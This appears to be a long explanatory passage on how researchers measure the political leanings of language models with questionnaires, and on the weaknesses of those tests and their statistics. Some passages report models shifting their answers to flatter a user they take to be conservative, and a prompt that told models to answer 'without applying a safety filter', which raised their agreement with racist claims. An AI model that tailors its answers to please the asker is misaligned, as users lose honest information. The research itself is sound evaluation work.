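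The distance between a model and a country also doesn't show whether the model is to the country's left or right. If a country's average answer on income equality is 6 out of 10, a model that answers 4 is as far to its left as a model that answers 8 is to its right. To find the direction, a researcher has to subtract the country's average from the model's answer on each economic question and keep the sign.

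A country's average combines the answers of people who disagree, such as socialists and conservatives in Finland, so it isn't a political position within that country. A model that matched the Finnish average on every question would, if anything, look like a centrist in Finland, and it might resemble hardly anyone there. If half the population answers 2 and the other half answers 9, the average is 5.5, even though nobody gave that answer.

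Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how much a country's average leaves out. They gave ten models questions from the European Social Survey and calculated how close each model was to each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. The respondent's country explained only 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in closeness, depending on the model, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

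Adding 15 personal characteristics, such as education, income and religion, raised the share to between 28 and 43 per cent. The models were generally closer to people who were better educated, better off and less religious. That doesn't place the models on the left or right either, since such people can be permissive on social questions and still oppose redistribution.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average scores, but Wightman and colleagues note that both tended to choose the middle of the scale. Middle answers are never very far from anyone else's, so some of the closeness may not reflect the models' opinions.

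### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

The World Values Survey interviews about 1,200 people in a typical country because each person adds information about the population. Asking one model the same question 1,200 times only gives a precise estimate of how that model responds to one prompt. The margin of error shrinks with more runs, even if a slightly different prompt would produce another answer.

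Asseri and Asseri collected 288,000 answers from JEV by sending it 1,200 prompts 30 times in each of eight formats. For 83 to 89 per cent of the prompts, depending on the format, the model's most likely answer was the same all 30 times. They therefore based their margins of error on 12 matched pairs of invented Saudis and Americans rather than counting each repetition as a separate observation. They noted that even these pairs are not a sample of people.

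Variation between runs also differs from variation between people. If 60 per cent of Finns approve of a policy, the other 40 per cent do not, whereas a model that approves in 60 per cent of runs is a single system giving different answers, and lowering the temperature to zero could raise the figure to 100 per cent. A researcher learns more about how uncertain a model's position is from 30 differently worded prompts than from 30 runs of the same one.

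## Giving several political tests to the same models

A single questionnaire can give misleading results because of its wording, its scoring or the point it treats as the centre. Researchers can find out how much a result depends on the test by giving the same models several tests. On economic questions, different tests mostly place a model on the same side of the centre, but they agree less on how models rank from most to least left-wing. On authority and personal freedom, they sometimes place the same model on opposite sides of the centre.

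### Eleven tests and 24 chatbots

In a 2024 study, Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 tests (401 questions in total), including the Pew quiz. The study ran in December 2023 and January 2024, so its scores don't describe current models. Rozado chose most of the tests because they ranked highly in Google searches. Four of the 11 are on the same website, IDRlabs, and two are the American and British editions of iSideWith, a quiz that matches people with parties, so the study had fewer than 11 independent measurements.

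The program put a random opening phrase, from a list of 18, before each question and a random closing phrase, from a list of 28, after it. If a reply didn't select an answer, the program tried again, up to ten times. After that it left the question blank, or picked an answer at random on the three tests that don't accept blanks. It picked a random answer for only 105 of 96,240 questions. On average, 11 per cent of a chatbot's replies were invalid, but for GPT-4 it was 33 per cent, mostly because it responded that it had no political preferences.

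Retrying questions that a model declines fills the gaps, but the test may then score an unusual reply as if it were typical. A model that declines nine times out of ten has a 65 per cent chance of answering at least once in ten tries.

The chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis of the Political Compass, well inside the left-libertarian quadrant. The table compares these scores with results from the other tests that have two main scales. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, measured as the distance from the midpoint in standard deviations.

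| Test | Economic or left-right scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | Left (2.13) | Libertarian (2.57) |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | Left (2.03) | No significant lean |
| Political Coordinates Test | Left (1.07) | Libertarian (1.45) |
| Eysenck Political Test | Left (1.61) | Tender-minded (1.87) |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Left (1.05) | For personal freedom (0.94) |
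| Nolan Test | No significant lean | Slightly for personal freedom (0.86) |

The average chatbot scored on the economic left in five of the six tests. The two iSideWith quizzes gave similar results. In the American edition, the chatbots agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians. In the British edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

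The exception is the Nolan Test, which classified most of the chatbots as centrist. This is surprising because the World's Smallest Political Quiz, which also has an economic and a personal scale, put most of the same chatbots in its progressive region. On the personal scale, where the midpoint of both tests is 50, the chatbots averaged 71 on the World's Smallest Political Quiz and 57 on the Nolan Test. The effect sizes are still almost the same, because the chatbots' scores were also closer together on the Nolan Test. An effect size shows how consistently the models fall on one side of the midpoint and does not measure how extreme they are.

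Rozado does not explain the disagreement and calls for more work on whether such tests are valid. The results may differ because the tests put the centre in different places. If a test's right-wing statements are easy to reject, a respondent with mild left-wing views will look strongly left-wing. Only a sample of ordinary people who had taken both tests could show which midpoint is closer to public opinion.

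### How much the scores moved between retakes

Rozado measured how much a model's scores varied over ten attempts at a test by dividing their standard deviation by their average. The median was 8 per cent, or 6.7 per cent for the chatbots alone. Rozado used this figure to answer the criticism, made in the title of Röttger and colleagues' paper, that the Political Compass is a "spinning arrow" when researchers apply it to language models. The results lean the same way across retakes, models and tests, which contradicts that description.

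The percentage is a poor measure of stability, though, because it depends on where the scale's zero is. A model with an average of −3.69 on the Compass and a standard deviation of 0.30 has a variation of 8 per cent. If the makers relabelled the same axis from 0 to 20, the average would become 6.31 and the variation would fall to 5 per cent, although no answer had changed. A model with an average close to zero could have a variation of several hundred per cent. Standard deviations in points are easier to interpret, at least within one test.

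Rozado also repeated the experiment with a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, longer replies and no closing phrase telling the model to choose. The chatbots' results hardly changed, but invalid replies rose from 11 to 20 per cent. These were small changes to the setup, and the results could still shift more when the prompt gives the model more freedom.

### What random answers would score

A political lean means little unless it is larger than random answers could produce. Rozado therefore included an imaginary model that picked every answer at random, and its scores were near the centre of the charts.

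A model that answers the Compass at random can still show a sizeable lean in a single run. Debevc and colleagues report standard deviations for random answers of 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Averaging ten runs divides these by √10, to 0.63 and 0.38, so 95 per cent of ten-run averages from random answers would fall within about 1.2 points of zero on the economic axis and 0.7 on the social axis. The average chatbot was much further from zero on both axes.

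A preference for one answer option could explain the chatbots' average social score on the Compass, but not their economic score. Answering "strongly disagree" to everything gives a social score of −4.36, close to the chatbots' average of −4.19, but an economic score of zero. Rozado argues that a preference for certain options could not have produced the results, since random answers score near the centre, but a model that favours one option isn't answering at random.

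Researchers can detect such a habit by reversing the statements. The Russian news article *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes such a test by Unslop.run, a small laboratory that makes tools for detecting AI-written text. The laboratory gave 16 models the Compass 30 times in the original wording and 30 times with the statements reversed, so that "the rich are too highly taxed" became a claim that they are not taxed enough. A model that rejected everything would have moved to the authoritarian side once the scoring allowed for the reversal. Fifteen of the 16 models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, and reversing the statements made no noticeable difference. The experiment's author warned that it was not fully rigorous, but the result is good evidence that current models respond to the content of the statements.

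### Base models near the centre

Rozado also gave the tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Their scores were close to the centre and mostly indistinguishable from those of an imaginary model that answers at random. The scores are therefore weak evidence that training on internet text leaves a model neutral and that the later training makes it lean left.

The data are too poor to show whether the base models absorbed a political lean from their training text. About 42 per cent of their replies were invalid, and many of the rest were incoherent. Rozado checked a sample of the labels that GPT-3.5 had assigned to the replies, and agreed with 93 per cent of them for chatbots (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91) but only 56 per cent for base models (0.41). Mislabelled replies add noise, which pulls a score towards what random answers would produce. A base model could therefore have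 a lean and still score near zero because it can't take the test properly. Rozado acknowledges that the lean might show only after further training had taught the model to answer questions, even if that training was politically neutral.

A later paper, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models. The tuned versions were further left on the Compass's economic axis, by 0.37 points for the smaller model and 3.75 for the larger, but also closer to the authoritarian end of the social axis, by 3.29 and 1.59 points respectively. This suggests that further training doesn't simply move a model from the centre into the left-libertarian corner.

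### Four ways to score zero

Rozado points out that a central score can come from consistently moderate views or from strong views on both sides that cancel out. It can also come from answers with no pattern, as the base models show, and one recent model's results raise another possibility. The invented example below scores answers to four economic statements, over two runs, from −2 (strongly left-wing) to +2 (strongly right-wing).

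| Respondent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 |
| Mixed | −2, +2, −2, +2 | −2, +2, −2, +2 | 0 |
| Random | +2, −1, −2, +1 | −1, −2, +1, +2 | 0 |
| Split between runs | −2, −2, −2, −2 | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 0 |

All four respondents have the same average, but a user would experience each very differently. Researchers can tell them apart by checking how strong the answers are, whether they stay the same when the test is repeated, and whether the answers within a run are consistent with each other.

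Grok 4.5 was the one exception among Unslop.run's 16 models. Its answers were consistent within each run but differed between runs. In about half of the runs it favoured free markets and agreed that the rich pay too much tax. In the others it took the opposite position, and its answers were on the left, like those of the other models. Its average economic score was slightly left of centre, but according to Antipov hardly any single run scored close to that average.

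That pattern suggests that the statements in a run shared a conversation, because a model given each statement separately cannot match its answers to earlier ones. It also fits Shanahan and colleagues' account of a chatbot as a role-player, in which the first few answers narrow down the character and the rest follow from it. Rozado's method, which uses a fresh conversation for every question, might have hidden the split. Each run would have mixed left-wing and right-wing answers, and Grok 4.5 would have looked like a stable model with mixed views.

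### Three tests and 26 newer models

Sakhawat and colleagues' main experiment used newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They ran each of three tests ten times on 26 models, which produced 780 sets of scores. The first test was the Political Compass. The second, SapplyValues, has 46 statements and scores authority separately from cultural progressivism, which the Compass's social axis may combine. The third, 8 Values, has 70 statements and four scales: economic equality, diplomacy, liberty and social progress. The researchers entered the answers on the tests' own websites, so they didn't need to reconstruct the scoring.

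The prompt described the Compass as a standardised test for research and "NOT about your personal beliefs". For the other two tests, which have a neutral option, it instructed the models to choose that option only if they could not judge a statement. These instructions probably reduced refusals, but they make it less certain that the models would give the same answers without them.

The models' average position on the Compass, calculated from the published scores, was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.32 on the social axis. The economic average is identical to Rozado's and the social average is 0.13 points lower, although the two studies tested mostly different models about two years apart. The exact match is a coincidence, but the Compass gave similar average results for chatbots in both studies.

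Sakhawat and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in scores came from differences between models. The measure they used is

η² = variation between models' averages / total variation,

where the total also includes variation between runs of the same model. If every model got exactly the same score each time, η² would be 1. The results ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 for the nine scales and exceeded 0.90 for six of them. In other words, knowing which model took a test lets a researcher predict its score quite accurately.

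This shows that the tests are reliable, but not that they measure the same thing. For example, two OpenAI models come out in opposite orders on economics in the Compass and SapplyValues. On the Compass, GPT-5 is 2.1 points to the left of GPT-OSS-120B (−5.39 against −3.30), while on SapplyValues it is 2.4 points to the right (−2.00 against −4.40). Both gaps are more than twice the standard deviation between runs of either model, so a researcher who repeated either test would probably find the same order again.

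The next table shows how closely the scales agree across models. The first three rows give the correlations with SapplyValues that Sakhawat and colleagues report. The rest come from the average scores they publish for each model. If two scales run in opposite directions, a negative correlation would indicate agreement.

| Pair of scales | Correlation | If both measured the same thing |
|---|---|---|
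| Compass economic, SapplyValues economic | 0.55 | Close to 1 |
| Compass social, SapplyValues authority | 0.05 | Close to 1 |
| Compass social, SapplyValues progressive | −0.64 | Close to −1 |
| Compass economic, 8 Values equality | −0.71 | Close to −1 |
| Compass social, 8 Values liberty | −0.82 | Close to −1 |
| Compass social, 8 Values progress | −0.80 | Close to −1 |
| SapplyValues authority, 8 Values liberty | −0.08 | Close to −1 |

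On economics, all 26 models are left of centre on the Compass, and 25 of them are also left of centre on the other two tests. The exception, Grok 4, scores slightly left of centre on the Compass and slightly right of it on the others. The order of the models is only moderately similar from test to test. A correlation of 0.55 means that scores on one test explain about 30 per cent of the variation in scores on the other.

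### Whether the models are libertarian

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the Compass's social axis measures cultural progressivism rather than attitudes to authority. If so, the label "libertarian" is misleading, because a model could get it with answers that accept same-sex couples and reject corporal punishment, even if its answers showed no objection to a powerful state.

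The Compass and SapplyValues place most of the models on opposite sides of the libertarian–authoritarian axis, which is a more serious problem than the correlation alone suggests. The Compass puts 25 of the 26 models on the libertarian side. Average scores on SapplyValues put 21 of them on the authoritarian side, although most are close to the centre. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the most libertarian Compass score, at −7.79, but is slightly authoritarian on SapplyValues, at +1.30.

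SapplyValues' authority scale may be the faulty one, because it agrees with neither the Compass nor the liberty scale of 8 Values. The 8 Values scale puts 23 of the 26 models on the side of liberty and ranks them in much the same order as the Compass does. Apart from Grok 4, the models also differ little on the SapplyValues scale, and their order there may depend on how they interpret a few statements.

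On 8 Values, the more progressive models also tend to be more in favour of liberty, and the two scales correlate at 0.86. The Compass tracks both about equally well, so 8 Values can't show which of them the Compass is measuring. "Socially liberal" is therefore a safer description of these models than "libertarian". The way to learn what a model thinks about surveillance, police powers or one-party rule is to look at its answers on those subjects.

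### Checking the statistics

With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.21 to 0.77, and the one for 0.05 runs from −0.34 to 0.43. A single unusual model can also change the results substantially. Leaving out Grok 4 lowers the economic correlation between the Compass and SapplyValues from about 0.53, as calculated from the published averages, to 0.37. The correlation between the Compass's social axis and SapplyValues' authority scale remains weak without Grok 4, at −0.19.

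Sakhawat and colleagues compare closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, with models that anyone can download. They report that the closed models are more progressive on SapplyValues, with a probability below 10⁻²⁴ of so large a difference arising by chance. The test treats the 110 observations in each group as independent, but they are ten runs each of 11 models. Running GPT-5 ten times gives a researcher very little information about closed models in general, even though it gives a lot about GPT-5 itself.

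When each of the 13 closed and 13 open models that the study lists is represented by one average, the means are 4.4 for closed models and 2.9 for open ones, with a p-value of about 0.01. That is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a difference. The evidence is weaker than this p-value would normally indicate, because seven of the closed models come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training.

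The paper also reports that 96.3 per cent of the models are in the Compass's left-libertarian quadrant. The published scores put 25 of the 26 models there, which is 96.2 per cent. The exception is Cohere's Command R, which is just on the authoritarian side. The reported figure matches 26 out of 27, so the count probably included an extra entry. The error barely changes this percentage, but the extra entry could also have affected other results.

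Sakhawat and colleagues also argue that 8 Values sorts the models into clearer groups than the Compass does. They base this on a silhouette score, which is higher when models are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. With two groups, 8 Values scores 0.42 and the Compass 0.34, but they also report higher scores for the Compass with every number of groups from three to nine.

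A revised version of the paper tests seven models with ten differently worded prompts. The wording accounts for no more than 2 per cent of the variation on any scale. Differences between models account for 96 to 99 per cent on eight of the nine scales, but for only 73 per cent on SapplyValues' authority scale, which is another reason to be wary of it.

In this version, scales meant to measure the same trait in different tests have an average correlation of 0.82. That looks much better than the earlier results, but it is based on only seven models. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, scores +3.03 on the Compass's economic scale, while the other six score between −2.5 and −6.3. If two tests both place Grok far to the right of the rest, their economic scores can correlate highly even if they rank the other six differently.

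### Following models over time

Most studies test a set of models once, and companies soon replace those models. Maxim Lott, a television producer and journalist, runs TrackingAI, a website that repeatedly gives chatbots the Political Compass. According to Lott's *About TrackingAI*, the prompt shows a statement and the four possible answers, asks for a clear choice, and encourages the chatbot to explain it in two to five sentences. The site publishes each model's latest result, a monthly average and the individual answers.

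When a chatbot refuses, Lott's program asks the same question ten times. If it gets no answer, it scores the chatbot's most recent answer from an earlier day and marks the refusal. A model's position can therefore rest partly on old answers. If a company changed its chatbot to refuse every political question, the chatbot's dot on the chart would stay where it was, even though the model no longer took a position. The site shows how many questions each model refused, and readers should check that number before comparing dots.

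Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots both the Political Compass and Pew's typology quiz, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions on both tests. Leaving such models out would limit a study's findings to models that answer the questions.

Monthly averages also smooth out noise, but they can hide that a model like Grok 4.5 has two usual positions, because its average falls between them. TrackingAI uses only one political test, so it can show that a model's answers to these 62 statements have changed, but not whether another test would show the same change. Lott describes the position on the chart as an incomplete measure of a model's political behaviour.

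The site's often-repeated summary, that every major AI is economically left-wing and relatively libertarian, dates from 2023, and Lott now labels it as historical. Unslop.run's results from July 2026 suggest that it is still broadly true on the Compass, except for Grok. The 16 models' repeat scores had a spread of 0.2 to 1.2 points. According to Antipov, the self-descriptions of fifteen models were closer to the economic centre than their scores. That could mean that the self-descriptions are inaccurate, or that the Compass puts the centre too far to the right. The experiment can't show which, because it had no sample of people who took the test and described their own positions.

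### Averaging the tests

Rozado has since combined several tests to reduce dependence on any one of them. In one later analysis, he converted scores from the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test to a common scale and averaged them into one economic and one social score. *New results of state of the art LLMs* used four tests and found that newer models were still left of centre. Grok 3 was closer to the centre than the others, and this was clearer in the average of the four tests than in the separate results.

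Averaging scores from several tests works if the tests have different errors, because some of these will cancel out. It works less well for the social score, since one test may measure cultural views and another attitudes to authority, and the average of the two has no clear meaning. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the tests share. If every test's neutral point is to the right of public opinion, the neutral point of the average will be too.

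All these tests are multiple-choice. Rozado accepts in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that every political test has its own calibration biases, and that making a model choose from a list is unlike the way most people use models. Adding a twelfth multiple-choice test would not show how a model answers in its own words.

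## What happens when a model is not forced to choose an answer

Nearly all the scores so far come from prompts that told a model to pick an answer from a list. Without that instruction, the same model might have declined to answer, argued for both sides or taken the opposite position. In early 2024, Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass to test how much the instruction affects a model's answers. Their results led many researchers to change how they give such tests.

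### Ten studies out of twelve

"Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" reviews 12 earlier studies that gave the Compass to a language model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four answers. One of those ten teams wrote that this gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". In the other two studies, the model wrote freely and a classifier labeled its text as agreement or disagreement.

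Only three teams had done more to check their results than repeat the same prompts. When one of them negated the propositions, GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but moved much closer to the centre. This was an early sign that part of its score came from how it responds to statements in general. All 12 studies tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else, so their agreement was largely about one model.

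### From a polite request to a threat

The first experiment gave ten models each proposition and the four possible answers, but no instruction to choose. The second experiment added one of four instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the harshest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not comply.

| Model | Valid answers without an instruction | Effect of the instructions |
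|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or no valid answers, however strong the instruction |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None from one, a single answer from the other | At least 80.6% valid |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions but not with threats |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Complied best with the mildest instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Complied best with the mildest instruction |
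| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with every instruction |

Even the most compliant model failed to choose on about a quarter of the propositions. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies, drawn evenly from the ten models. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Only 6 of the 100 were outright refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Those 22 suggest that the strict matching rule discarded some replies with a political slant.

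Röttger and colleagues concluded that most models can't take the test unless researchers force them to choose an answer, and that a forced choice is poor evidence of a model's own values. Some pressure can be justified, since a user who gets "it depends" for an answer may well ask which side the model would choose. But pressure can change the model's answers as well as how often it refuses.

In a recent study of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, Debevc and colleagues included a prompt that told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), average agreement rose by 1.32 steps for "our race has many superior qualities" and by 1.20 for the claim that astrology explains many things. With this prompt, all 12 model variants scored more authoritarian, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The prompt probably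 made the models more willing to agree with whatever they read, because a shift in political leaning would not explain the change on astrology.

### Ten ways to ask the same question

The third experiment changed only the opening question. It used two models that nearly always complied, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer version of GPT-3.5, and kept the warning about the lost job in every prompt. Each model took the Compass with ten different openings, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". These are the results that Röttger and colleagues single out:

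| Model | Opening question | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | How do you perceive…? | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | State your opinion on… | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | What is your perspective on…? | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How do you perceive…? | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each model's two positions are about 3 points apart on the chart. Researchers cannot correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because GPT-3.5 scored less left-wing with "perceive" than without it, while Mistral scored more left-wing.

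Both gaps were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass website's chart for the 2020 election. That comparison shows little, because the site's makers placed the two politicians by their own judgement. The individual answers are better evidence. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers conflicted in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14.

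These figures also mean that GPT-3.5 did not contradict itself on 39 propositions, nor Mistral on 48. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models fall between a single stable character and the changing set of characters that Shanahan and colleagues describe. Part of the instability may come from setting the temperature to zero, because a nearly undecided model can then switch sides after a trivial change.

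### An opinion piece instead of a list

The last experiment removed the list of answers and instead prompted the same two models to write or speak about each proposition in ten situations, such as a blog post, a podcast or a town hall meeting. GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched those of human readers in at least 99 per cent of a sample of 200.

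GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them in most open-ended prompts. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any. The prompts still put some pressure on the models to choose a side by telling them to take a "clear stance". None of the four experiments let a model both write freely and decline to take a side, as it can in an ordinary conversation.

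Röttger and colleagues describe the open-ended answers as generally more right-wing and more libertarian. For GPT-3.5, 66.6 per cent of the changes on economic items were to the right, and 84.6 per cent of those on social items were towards the libertarian end. The figures for Mistral were 70.0 and 69.2 per cent. These percentages are based on few items. They are consistent with 4 of 6 economic and 11 of 13 social changes for GPT-3.5, and 7 of 10 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. The denominators add up to the reported totals of 19 and 23 changes.

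### A new position or a habit of disagreeing

A model that tended to disagree in free text would produce almost the same pattern. In Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the scoring, agreement is scored as authoritarian on 31 of the 43 social items and as libertarian on the other 12. If a model switched from agreeing to disagreeing on social items picked at random, 72 per cent of the switches would therefore look libertarian. The actual figure for the two models together was 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent.

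Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic items and right-wing on the other nine. But a model can only switch to disagreeing with statements it agreed with before, and for models that start on the left, most of those are left-wing. A general habit of disagreeing would therefore change more of their left-wing answers than their right-wing ones and move them to the right.

The models also seem to disagree too often for politics alone to explain it. In the sample that human readers checked, 79 per cent of the models' texts disagreed with the proposition. A respondent who took the libertarian side of every social item and the left-wing side of every economic one would disagree with 40 of the 61 items that affect the score, or 66 per cent. A consistent right-wing libertarian would also disagree with 40, and a consistent authoritarian of the left or right with only 21.

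Röttger and colleagues suggest that the open-ended answers may have been slightly steadier than the multiple-choice ones because the models have a general tendency to disagree. Giving the models reversed statements to write about would have tested this explanation.

The rightward shift did not recur in a similar test of newer models. Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer first and then pick the option that matched it. The models' average score was 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than when they picked an option directly. The comparison covers only 12 matching prompts per model, and neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. Still, the result does not support the idea that models are generally more right-wing when they write freely.

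### Whether the arrow spins

Rozado rejected the "spinning arrow" description of chatbots' scores because the scores kept leaning the same way. But he called the criticism of forced choice "more valid" and recommended studying which views dominate in models' longer, open-ended texts.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because Rozado and Röttger's team varied the wording differently. Röttger and colleagues used one opening for all 62 propositions, so any effect it had could build up over the whole test. Rozado drew a new opening and closing phrase at random for every question. Suppose one wording shifts the economic score by a point when used throughout, and other wordings shift it by similar amounts in either direction. If each of 18 equally weighted items gets its own random wording, most of these shifts cancel, and the typical shift in the total is about 1/√18,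 or 0.24 points. Rozado's small variation between retakes therefore shows that mixing wordings makes the average steadier, but not that the choice of wording doesn't matter.

Rozado is right about the direction. Neither of the two models Röttger and colleagues tested left its quadrant when the wording changed, as a model with no consistent leaning would have done. Debevc and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They tested each model with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format, and counted how often its most likely answer was on the left-wing or libertarian side, where chance would give 50 per cent. Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma model, scored 71 per cent on economic items and 70 per cent on social ones. The largest Qwen model scored 67 and 69 per cent. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest, scored 50 per cent on both, so it showed no overall leaning.

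Röttger and colleagues are right that a model's coordinates are not fixed, and that forcing it to choose an answer can produce a position it would not otherwise take. Rozado's experiments don't answer the second point, because nearly all of them told the model to choose. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* nevertheless relied partly on his findings to justify using forced choice.

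Models could also answer in a consistent direction for some reason other than a consistent leaning. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Compass, 25 questions from Pew's typology and a third set of survey questions. All six leaned left on all three. When the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved right, and this shift was eight times as large as the one in the opposite direction. On this account, the models adapt their answers to the kind of person they infer is giving them a political test.

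The models that leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, which the paper treats as a sign that models adapt to who they guess is asking. But a model that starts on the left has more room to move right, so both the correlation and the lopsided shift could arise without any such guess. The experiment shows that the direction of a model's measured leaning can change when the prompt identifies the person asking.

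### Whether current models still decline

Newer models rarely fail to choose an answer when a prompt tells them to. Gurgurov and colleagues gave seven open models the Compass with the instruction "Only give one choice", and 0.3 to 1.8 per cent of the English answers were unusable. The rate of unusable answers was much higher in Persian.

Some recent methods make refusal impossible. Debevc and colleagues' main experiment uses only the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer labels. If a model gave a 99 per cent probability to another opening, such as "As an AI", the method would still calculate a political position from the remaining 1 per cent.

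Models often avoid taking a side when they are not forced to choose. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if it took no position, even if it discussed the subject at length.

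Gemma refused to take a position on abortion for any user. Claude took one 35 per cent of the time for strongly conservative users and almost never for others. OpenAI's GPT answered every type of user and tended to agree with them. All of the systems would side with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can express a preference, and the refusals on abortion probably reflect how developers trained or configured the models.

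How often a model declines to take a side also depends on the task. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in the Swedish election. With neutrally worded prompts, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the issues, while at least half of Claude's were balanced on 31 and purely supportive on 21. No model refused most requests or wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. This differs from the disagreement of the two older models, although the researchers warn that their choice and wording of issues could explain the lack of opposition.

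Models refuse to write anything even less often. Amayuelas and colleagues counted 790 refusals among nearly 74,000 requests for political texts, or about 1 per cent. The models declined to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they declined to argue for it, so a study that dropped these refusals would lose more texts opposing positions than supporting them.

What researchers count therefore matters more than it did in 2024. A current model can give almost no invalid answers on a forced-choice test, write balanced essays when asked for help, and decline to take a side in conversation.

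### Whether wording matters less now

Wording seems to affect newer models less, but the improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Sakhawat and colleagues, for example, attribute 2 per cent of the variation to wording. With Grok included, their seven models' economic scores on the Compass had a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, so 2 per cent of the variance is a typical shift of about 0.4 points.

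The 3-point gaps that Röttger and colleagues report are between the two furthest apart of ten results, which usually differ by about three standard deviations. The typical shift on each axis was therefore nearer 0.5 to 0.8 points. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that wording effects have fallen by perhaps half and have not disappeared.

Models that reason before answering may give more consistent answers across prompts. Debevc and colleagues compared Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode on and off. With it on, the spread of scores across prompts was typically 44 per cent smaller on the social axis and 15 per cent smaller on the economic axis. The average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left, so reasoning did more than make the scores more consistent. However, the two modes ran with different settings, which could account for some of the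 difference.

Rewording has a larger effect when the new words have political associations. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of questions that differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Seven open models took opposite sides on the two versions in 16.9 per cent of pairs, and three closed models did so in 4.2 per cent. The models tended to move towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The terms can imply different judgements, so the two versions are not neutral paraphrases, but users often choose such terms.

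Rewording a World Values Survey question often shifts a model's answer along the scale without reversing its position. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tested older models on 249 of the survey's questions, each worded eight ways. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3 per cent of the questions, but on 95.5 per cent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it. The contradictions that Röttger and colleagues found are more serious, because they counted only changes between agreement and disagreement.

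### The order of the answers and the pull of "agree"

The position of an answer in the list can matter as well as its content. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on World Values Survey questions, varying both the questions and the lists of answers. Every model chose the last option disproportionately often, some much more than others. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale shifted a small model's average survey answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the survey's ten-point scales, that would be 1.8 points, enough to move a model across the midpoint.

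On the Compass, the last option is normally "strongly agree", so a preference for the last option can't explain why models score as libertarian, though a preference for the first option could. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* controls for both preferences by showing the answers in each order and averaging the results.

Only reversed statements can reveal a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, which averaging the two orders doesn't remove. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared ordinary and reversed items from psychological questionnaires in 56 models and attributed most of the models' apparent consistency to response habits. Answers to political statements may be less affected by these habits, judging by Unslop.run's test with a reversed Compass.

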